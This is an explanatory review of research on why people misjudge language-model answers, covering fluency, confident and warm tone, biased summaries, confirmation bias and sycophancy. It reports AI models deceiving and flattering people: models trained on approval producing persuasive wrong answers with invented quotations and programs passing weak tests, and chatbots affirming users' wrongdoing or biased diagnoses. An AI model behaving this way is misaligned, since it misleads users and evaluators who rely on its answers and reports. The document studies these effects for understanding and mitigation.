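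### Why the cues work better for human authors

Relying on surface cues makes some sense when a person wrote the text. Someone who writes clearly about kidney disease has probably spent a long time learning about it, and someone who knows little will struggle to fill three coherent pages. A colleague who claims to be certain risks embarrassment if the claim is wrong, so people have a reason to hedge when they are unsure. Warmth is also some evidence of honesty, since a friend who cares about the listener has less reason to mislead them. These cues are imperfect, but they are easier to produce with knowledge or goodwill.

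A language model can easily produce a fluent, long answer in a confident or friendly tone, even when it lacks the relevant information. It can describe a nonexistent court case as smoothly as a real one, and it does not risk embarrassment by sounding certain when it is wrong. A one-line instruction can make its answers longer or friendlier without making them more accurate.

Scientific papers offer a large test of what happens to a cue, such as complex writing, when it becomes easy to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). They used word statistics in the abstracts to identify papers probably written with a model's help. They scored the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether each preprint from 2023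 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a model, but a lower chance among those written with one. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. These are correlations, the method for detecting model use misses authors who edit heavily, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Publication is also only a rough sign of quality. Still, an editor who used polished, complex prose to sort the model-assisted papers would on average have favoured the weaker ones. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who lose this cue will rely instead on the reputation of the author or university.

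### The calibration and discrimination gaps

A model often has some information about whether its answer is right, but the reader doesn't see it. When a model chooses between options A, B, C and D, it assigns a probability to each, and answers with a higher probability are right more often. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with how confident people were in the answer when they read only the model's words.

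They defined the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own internal confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A reader could have one gap without the other. For example, someone who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right would be well calibrated for a model that is right 60% of the time, but couldn't tell which answers were correct.

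To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into groups by stated confidence. In each group they took the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then averaged these differences according to the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |confidence<sub>m</sub> − accuracy<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a reader is 90% confident in 100 answers of which 60 are right, and 50% confident in another 100 of which 50 are right, the error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0, or 0.15.

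The measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. A third used short-answer trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are long out of date. For the trivia, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence by asking it whether its answer was true and recording the probability it gave to "true". Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

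| Questions and model | Participants | Model's accuracy on the question set | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 41 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 39 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o mini | 42 | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the two curves are normal and equally wide, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the people. People also overestimated how often each of the three models was right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the calibration error was about 0.29, and it was nearly the same whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

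The overestimation partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models did worse than they would have on the full collections. A participant who correctly judged GPT-3.5's usual accuracy would still have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a hard set still contains both.

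### Longer explanations and more confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. Another 179 people saw answers worded with low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Replies without an explanation were about 9 words long.

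People gave higher confidence ratings to answers with more confident wording, as one would hope, but also to answers with longer explanations. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. In signal detection terms, a hundred words of reasoning lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer without improving discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly, and note that other researchers found a similar preference for length among people judging peer reviews.

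The researchers had assigned the confidence wording without regard to how sure the model was, so it wasn't a useful cue. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they kept only the trials in which the wording and the model's internal confidence were, by chance, both low, both medium or both high. In these trials both gaps narrowed for all three models. This result is a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to trust the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

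In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording made them better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. They picked the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The wording could help them recognise a doubtful answer, but they still didn't know the right one. The experiments could not show the main benefit of such a warning, because participants could not withhold judgement or look anything up, as a person at home can.

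### Warmth and conversation

A friendly tone is weaker evidence of accuracy than confident wording, because an opening like "Amazing question!" has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, including one on plant diversity, each with an answer from GPT-4.1, and let them search the web. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and a cheerful opening and ending.

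Participants were probably readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.1 when the answer was wrong (p = 0.030) and by about 1.9 when it was right (p = 0.057). The first effect was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but they are nearly the same size. Yazan and colleagues present the increased agreement with wrong answers as a way in which warmth increases overreliance, but there is little sign that warmth made participants worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had no measurable effect on how many questions they got right.

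People in this experiment were also much less likely to agree with a chatbot's answer if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and this effect was about as strong for right answers as for wrong ones. They were no more likely to open another website when the answer was wrong, so nothing on the surface of the false answers seems to have prompted them to look further.

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how a chatbot's tone affects the credibility of false health advice. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list and received false information in a more or less conversational style. The errors were crude. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger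 can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational style makes people less likely to apply this assumption, which normally makes them a little wary of a machine's advice. This explanation fits Yazan and colleagues' results, because if people become less wary of machines in general, their willingness to accept correct and wrong answers should rise equally. Liao and Sundar could not test this because all the information they gave participants was false.

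The researchers also varied whether participants could verify the answer. One group could not, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer before going on, while a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When the button was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked it. Those participants may already have been suspicious, which could explain part of the difference in that group.

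### Summaries that change the tone

Tone can also mislead when it is part of the content. People read a summary of a product review partly to learn how much the reviewer liked the product. If the summary is more cheerful than the review, they will get the wrong impression, even though each statement in it may be accurate. They can't notice the change without reading the review, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

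Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested. In 10.12% of cases, the summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the text, which could make a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints read like a recommendation. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemma 3 27B and several smaller ones, all well behind current systems.

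UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, not the "32% more likely" given in the paper's abstract.

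However, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for 1,000 electronics reviews and four models. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change, from positive to neutral, occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. If the 32-point effect applied only to reviews that went from negative to positive, it would raise willingness to buy by less than one percentage point across all reviews, and summaries that toned down praise might cancel that out.

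The headline rate of sentiment change also depends on automated labels. In the earlier version, GPT-4o mini labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change whenever the two labels differed. Some of the small shifts may therefore come from borderline texts that the model happened to label differently. The buying test is good evidence that readers follow a summary's tone when it reverses the original, but poor evidence that summaries make people buy more in general.

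### How training on approval can reward persuasive errors

Models may learn to produce misleading cues because people reward those cues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to rate or compare a model's outputs. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. If the raters can't check an answer, their approval depends partly on how convincing it is, and the reward model learns to give convincing answers higher scores.

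Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of well-argued wrong answers, and 20% of badly argued ones. Replacing a badly argued wrong answer with a correct one raises expected approval by 70 percentage points, while arguing the same wrong answer well raises it by 40. A model therefore gains more approval by finding the correct answer, but when it can't, it can still gain some by making the wrong answer more persuasive.

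Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may be one reason explanations sound surer than the model's internal confidence warrants, since people tend to prefer detailed answers. They also suggest a cause unrelated to raters. A model writes its explanation after its answer, and each new word has to fit the text before it, which may produce a one-sided defence of that answer.

Approval can distort a model's behaviour in real products too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. This was an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

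The best-known experiment on persuasive errors is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a small DeepSeek model to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their pilot study found that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

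Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and up to three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
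| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the accuracy of the outputs, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they were not making less effort. They found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing than the original model's, which were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Some of the wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

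Later work has seriously weakened the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore teach the model to argue well but hardly to answer correctly, as in the example above where the model can gain only by being more persuasive.

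Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward after fixing these faults and switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they put the faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward increased, so their other changes must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%, but the reward model in that experiment had the same fault. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

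Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators either, and the original results with those people are still some evidence. Readers with the passage at hand accepted more wrong answers when the arguments for them were better. Chandna and colleagues also agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment no longer supports the claim that a normal training process, in which the model has a fair chance of finding the right answer, will have this result.

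### When fluency is a fair cue

Judging answers by their fluency has a reasonable defence. Newer models write better than older ones and make fewer mistakes, so a person who trusts the better-written answer will tend to trust the better model.

Suppose half of a collection of answers comes from a weak model that is right 60% of the time and writes fluently 20% of the time. The other half comes from a strong model that is right 95% of the time and writes fluently 90% of the time. Each model's fluent answers are as accurate as its clumsy ones. Across the whole collection, though, about 89% of the fluent answers are right, compared with 64% of the clumsy ones. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer therefore has good reason to prefer the fluent ones.

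Once the reader knows that an answer came from the strong model, its fluency is no further evidence that it is correct, because the model's fluent and clumsy answers are both right 95% of the time. Most people are in this position, because they use one assistant at a time and want to know whether to accept the answer it has just given. Fluency may be a good reason to choose that assistant or to accept its answers more readily, but it can't help them find the errors.

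A cue helps a reader tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones only if it differs between them. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the length of an explanation did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did, at least in the simulation, so some features of style are worth a reader's attention. Polish is a useful guide for comparing different models only if it improves along with accuracy. Wen and colleagues' training had faults, but it produced models that evaluators approved of more often even though they were hardly more accurate.

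## Favouring answers that fit what one already believes

People judge an answer partly by whether it agrees with what they already think. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for one's existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by the psychologist Nickerson, who described the bias as mostly unintentional and found it in how people search for, interpret and remember information. It is stronger when people are committed to the belief, the evidence is ambiguous, the source seems credible and they want the conclusion to be true. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own vague symptoms may meet all four conditions.

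Suppose a woman with frequent headaches asks a chatbot what is causing them. If she already suspects her new glasses and the chatbot happens to suggest them too, she may readily accept the answer because it matches her suspicion. If she has no theory, she may get the idea of the glasses from the chatbot and then look for web pages that link glasses to headaches. If she mentions her suspicion in the question, the chatbot may name the glasses as the cause because she did.

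She ends up more convinced each time, but her confidence is not equally justified. If she hadn't revealed her suspicion to the chatbot, its answer that the glasses were to blame is some evidence for it. Pages that she found by searching for the chatbot's answer are weaker evidence, because she would probably have found a few even if the answer were wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed with any suspicion, its answer gives her no evidence.

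### Confirmation, anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of an initial number on later estimates. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls it one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. For example, a homeowner who expected to pay £200 for a repair might raise their estimate to £350 after a chatbot suggests £500. Anchoring differs from confirmation bias because it can pull people away from what they believed, and from automation bias because the number need not come from a machine.

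Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias can occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes anchoring on the first suggestion and favouring information that confirms one's beliefs as mental shortcuts that contribute to automation bias. A researcher can separate the three by changing one thing at a time. If people follow the same advice just as often when they think a human gave it, they aren't following it because it came from a machine. If they accept advice equally often whether or not it fits their own view, confirmation bias isn't the reason.

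Time pressure seems to affect anchoring and confirmation bias differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made one estimate alone and a second with an AI's recommendation. They gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's. Their second estimates still shifted towards the AI's, whether this made them better or worse, and shifted more under time pressure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people anchor more on AI advice when time is short.

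Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe another pathology experiment, by Rosbach and colleagues, in which the AI sometimes repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of the percentage of tumour. This reinforced the mistake, an effect that Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. The effect was weaker under time pressure, perhaps because a hurried person has less time to form a firm view for the AI to confirm, though this explanation is a guess.

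### When an answer matches an existing belief

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with their diagnosis. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so that half agreed with the participant's first choice.

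Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as strong confirmation bias, but an unbiased person could produce much the same pattern. Suppose someone gives their own diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two wrong diagnoses. If the AI agrees with them, they should become about 82% confident in their diagnosis. If the AI picks another diagnosis, they should be about 61% confident in that one and only 26% in their own. They should then switch, but their confidence in their final choice would rise only from 50% to 61%.

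The participants switched less than half the time, which could mean that they clung to their first choice or that they had a lower opinion of the AI. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether agreement led to more mistakes, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

Agreement between a person and a model is good evidence when they make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they always make mistakes on the same questions, that figure falls to 80%, so their agreement adds nothing. Common misconceptions, like the tempting wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, are dangerous because they can lead the person and the model to the same wrong answer.

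The same bias can cause false rejections. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. This is partly reasonable, because a source is more likely to be wrong when it contradicts a well-founded belief, but a reviewer who accepts only matching advice will not learn from it.

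### Researching an answer after seeing it

Confirmation bias can also protect a belief that someone got from an AI minutes earlier. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 106 non-expert freelancers research a model's answers. Each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. One asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, which the model translated as "cry" and "scream" respectively.

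For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted their estimates. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave final estimates. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

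After up to 16 hours of research each, people were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received research guidance from the model. On average, they did no better than if they had copied every answer from the model.

They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between their first and last estimates, they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. The difference was about a factor of two in the odds.

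The participants' comments suggest why. Several became more confident because they found nothing against the model's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another found a legal question too difficult and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually correct. Recchia and colleagues think people may also have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it.

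Offering people extra money for correct answers did not remove the effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in two waves, according to a longer version of the paper, also titled *Confirmation bias*. They paid everyone $17.50 per question and offered the 39 people in the second wave another $15 for almost every correct answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose in that wave too.

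To help them check each answer, half of the participants received guidance in the form of six questions to investigate, written by the same model, such as what exactly *klaku* means. The guidance made no significant difference to accuracy overall. In the first wave, people with guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% versus 74%), and in the second there was no measurable difference. People with guidance moved just as far towards wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards right ones.

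The quality of the guidance may explain this. Experts reviewed the model's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The result is therefore weak evidence of what good guidance could do.

Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main experiment varied much less, as one would expect if most people usually ended up with the model's answer. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, online research alone seems to have raised people's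 accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it did not improve the accuracy of people who had already seen the model's answer.

### An earlier success that may not last

Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in an influential 2022 experiment, in which people who talked to a language model while answering difficult questions did better than either unaided people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that it helped to question the model closely, for example by asking for specific facts or its detailed reasoning.

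Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign of this on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent no messages, and each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. On a second test, which asked about long stories, conversation length made no measurable difference.

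Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people taking the factual test gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spots a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. Together they get 80% right, 5 percentage points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, they get 96%, and the person adds only one point. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the person adds nothing.

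The evidence for this strategy is indirect. People probably sent more messages when a question was hard, so long conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if questioning the model helped.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues also had 192 people without web access talk to GPT-3.5 about questions like those in the main experiment. The model was right 75% of the time when asked directly, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. Others who first read the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, these arguments improved accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, so seeing the case for the other option may weaken people's attachment to the first answer they read.

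### How much confidence a failed search can justify

Becoming more confident in an answer after finding no contradiction is not always a bias. If the answer were wrong, the search might have revealed the error, so finding none makes the answer more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how good the search was.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. A person researches each answer and finds evidence against 40% of the wrong answers. They also find something that seems to contradict 5% of the right ones, perhaps because a web page is out of date. Out of 100 answers, 75 are right, and the person finds nothing against about 71 of them. They also find nothing against 15 of the 25 wrong answers. So about 71 of the 86 uncontradicted answers are right, and finding no contradiction justifies raising one's confidence in an answer from 75% to about 83%.

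In general, if p is the starting confidence, w the share of wrong answers that research contradicts and r the share of right ones, then

confidence after finding no contradiction = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

The table keeps p at 75% and r at 5% and varies w. The last column shows how confident, on average, a person who reasons correctly would be in the model's wrong answers after researching them, including those that the search contradicted.

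| Wrong answers contradicted | Confidence if no contradiction found | Confidence if contradiction found | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 16% | 31% |
| 40% | 83% | 27% | 60% |
| 20% | 78% | 43% | 71% |
| 10% | 76% | 60% | 74% |
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The less able someone is to find contradictions, the less their confidence in an answer should rise when they search and find no problem. Someone who can contradict only 10% of wrong answers should gain about one percentage point. At 5%, they contradict right and wrong answers equally often, so they learn nothing from the search. A person who can't follow a legal textbook may be close to this position, however long they spend reading it.

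The last column also gives a way to judge Recchia and colleagues' result. A person who reasons correctly will often become more confident in a particular wrong answer because their search failed to expose it. But their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall or stay the same, because the drops when they find a contradiction outweigh the rises when they don't. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they treated a failed search as stronger evidence than it was.

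Two other explanations are possible. The model gave only 12 wrong answers, and for some of those questions the easiest web pages to find may have supported the wrong answer. Participants may also have trusted the model too little when they first read its answer. If they later remembered that it was usually right, as the person with the difficult legal question did, their confidence would have risen for reasons unrelated to what they found. Either explanation would make "confirmation bias" a less accurate term, though neither would make the participants' research more useful.

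### Drafting first and finding sources afterwards

People who write with AI can fall into the same pattern. *Text First, Evidence Later?*, a forum post about academic writing, describes researchers who ask a model for a plausible draft and then hunt for citations to support it. Traditionally, researchers read the literature and weigh conflicting findings before writing a conclusion. When the conclusion comes first, they have a reason to stop at the first paper that seems to fit. The post offers anecdotes and opinion, so it can't show how common the habit is.

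A search for supporting sources is a poor test because it can succeed for false claims too. Suppose a researcher can find at least one supporting paper for 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Finding such a paper should raise their confidence in a claim from 75% to only about 79%. The search may still catch a claim the model invented, if nobody has published anything like it. It is much less likely to catch a claim that one weak study supports and five better ones contradict.

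The wording of a search can make this worse. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research in which people who wanted to know how caffeine affects health often searched for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", so they got results that matched what they already suspected. They did not recognise that their searches were biased. Batista and Griffiths add that people can learn efficiently by looking for examples that fit a theory when such examples are rare. This misleads them when the examples would also turn up if the theory were wrong.

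### Models that agree with the user

A model can also adjust its answer to fit the user's belief. This is a form of sycophancy, and training on human approval is one of its causes, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

A study published in *Science* in March 2026 measured how often AI models affirm users who ask for personal advice. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the methods. It reports that, for general advice questions, people affirmed users 39% of the time and models did so 47% more. The 47% appears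 to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The community had decided that every one of these posters was at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions that were harmful, deceptive or otherwise wrong, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

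The human responses used for comparison are harsher than most people's friends would be. They came from advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, and the researchers chose the Reddit posts because the community had condemned the poster. The models tested are also out of date. Even so, someone who asks whether they behaved badly wants an answer that depends on what they did, and these models often approved of conduct that most human readers had condemned.

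Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person at fault. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic response and others a more critical one.

People with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were also 28% less willing to apologise or make amends in the imagined conflicts and 10% less willing in the real ones. Yet they rated the sycophantic responses about 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

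These comparisons can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves or the critical one made them less sure. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to want to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error because human readers had already judged that the person was in the wrong.

### Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

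Batista and Griffiths show that sycophancy can mislead people who have no confirmation bias at all. They imagine a user who weighs evidence perfectly but believes that the chatbot's examples come from the real world. The user forms a hypothesis from some initial data d<sub>0</sub>, tells the chatbot about it, receives an example d<sub>1</sub>, and updates the probability of each hypothesis h by the usual rule:

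p(h | d<sub>0</sub>, d<sub>1</sub>) ∝ p(d<sub>1</sub> | h) × p(h | d<sub>0</sub>)

Examples drawn from the world would gradually lead the user toward the truth, but a sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis. The user then counts their own guess as new evidence for itself. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over users with different guesses, each hypothesis ends up exactly as probable as before the conversation. Users learn nothing overall, but each becomes increasingly sure of their initial guess.

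The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a user is 50% sure of a belief, and the chatbot agrees with 95% of true beliefs and 80% of false ones. Its agreement justifies only about 54% confidence. If the user wrongly thinks it agrees with just 20% of false beliefs, they will become about 83% confident.

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using a version of the psychologist Wason's 1960 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from the chatbot. A sequence such as 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it can't show participants that the narrower one is wrong.

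| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the model without special instructions. That model also raised people's confidence about as much as one set up to confirm their guesses. This is direct evidence that a fairly recent model can mislead people even when it isn't instructed to please them.

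The result may depend on the game, however. A model running a guessing game may offer examples that fit the player's guess because that seems like a natural next move, regardless of any tendency to flatter. The experiment also supports deliberate contradiction less strongly than the table suggests, because the difference between sequences that contradicted people's guesses and those that fitted them was not statistically significant.

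### Patients who suggest their own diagnosis

A patient's belief can also change a model's diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang, in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), tested this on 1,273 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o mini playing the patients. In the ordinary version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient favoured a wrong answer, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

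| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

All of these models are old. The one built for step-by-step reasoning, o1-mini, lost only about 2 points. Instructing the other models to watch for bias or to consider all the medical evidence helped a little at best. The most useful of these instructions recovered between 2.5 and 5.5 points.

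Zuo and colleagues argue that the models were conforming to the patient's view. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis, compared with the one-third expected by chance. But they had given the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which would probably have accounted for more than a third of the errors anyway. The patient's slanted description may also explain some of the fall in accuracy, since it would make the case harder for a human doctor too. Still, the large falls in the weaker models, including GPT-3.5's fall to the level of random guessing, are hard to explain without some deference to the patient.

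A real patient who suggested a diagnosis and heard it back from an apparently knowledgeable source might mistake that for a second opinion. The experiment had no human patients, so it can't show how many would be convinced.

### Novices who do not notice the agreement

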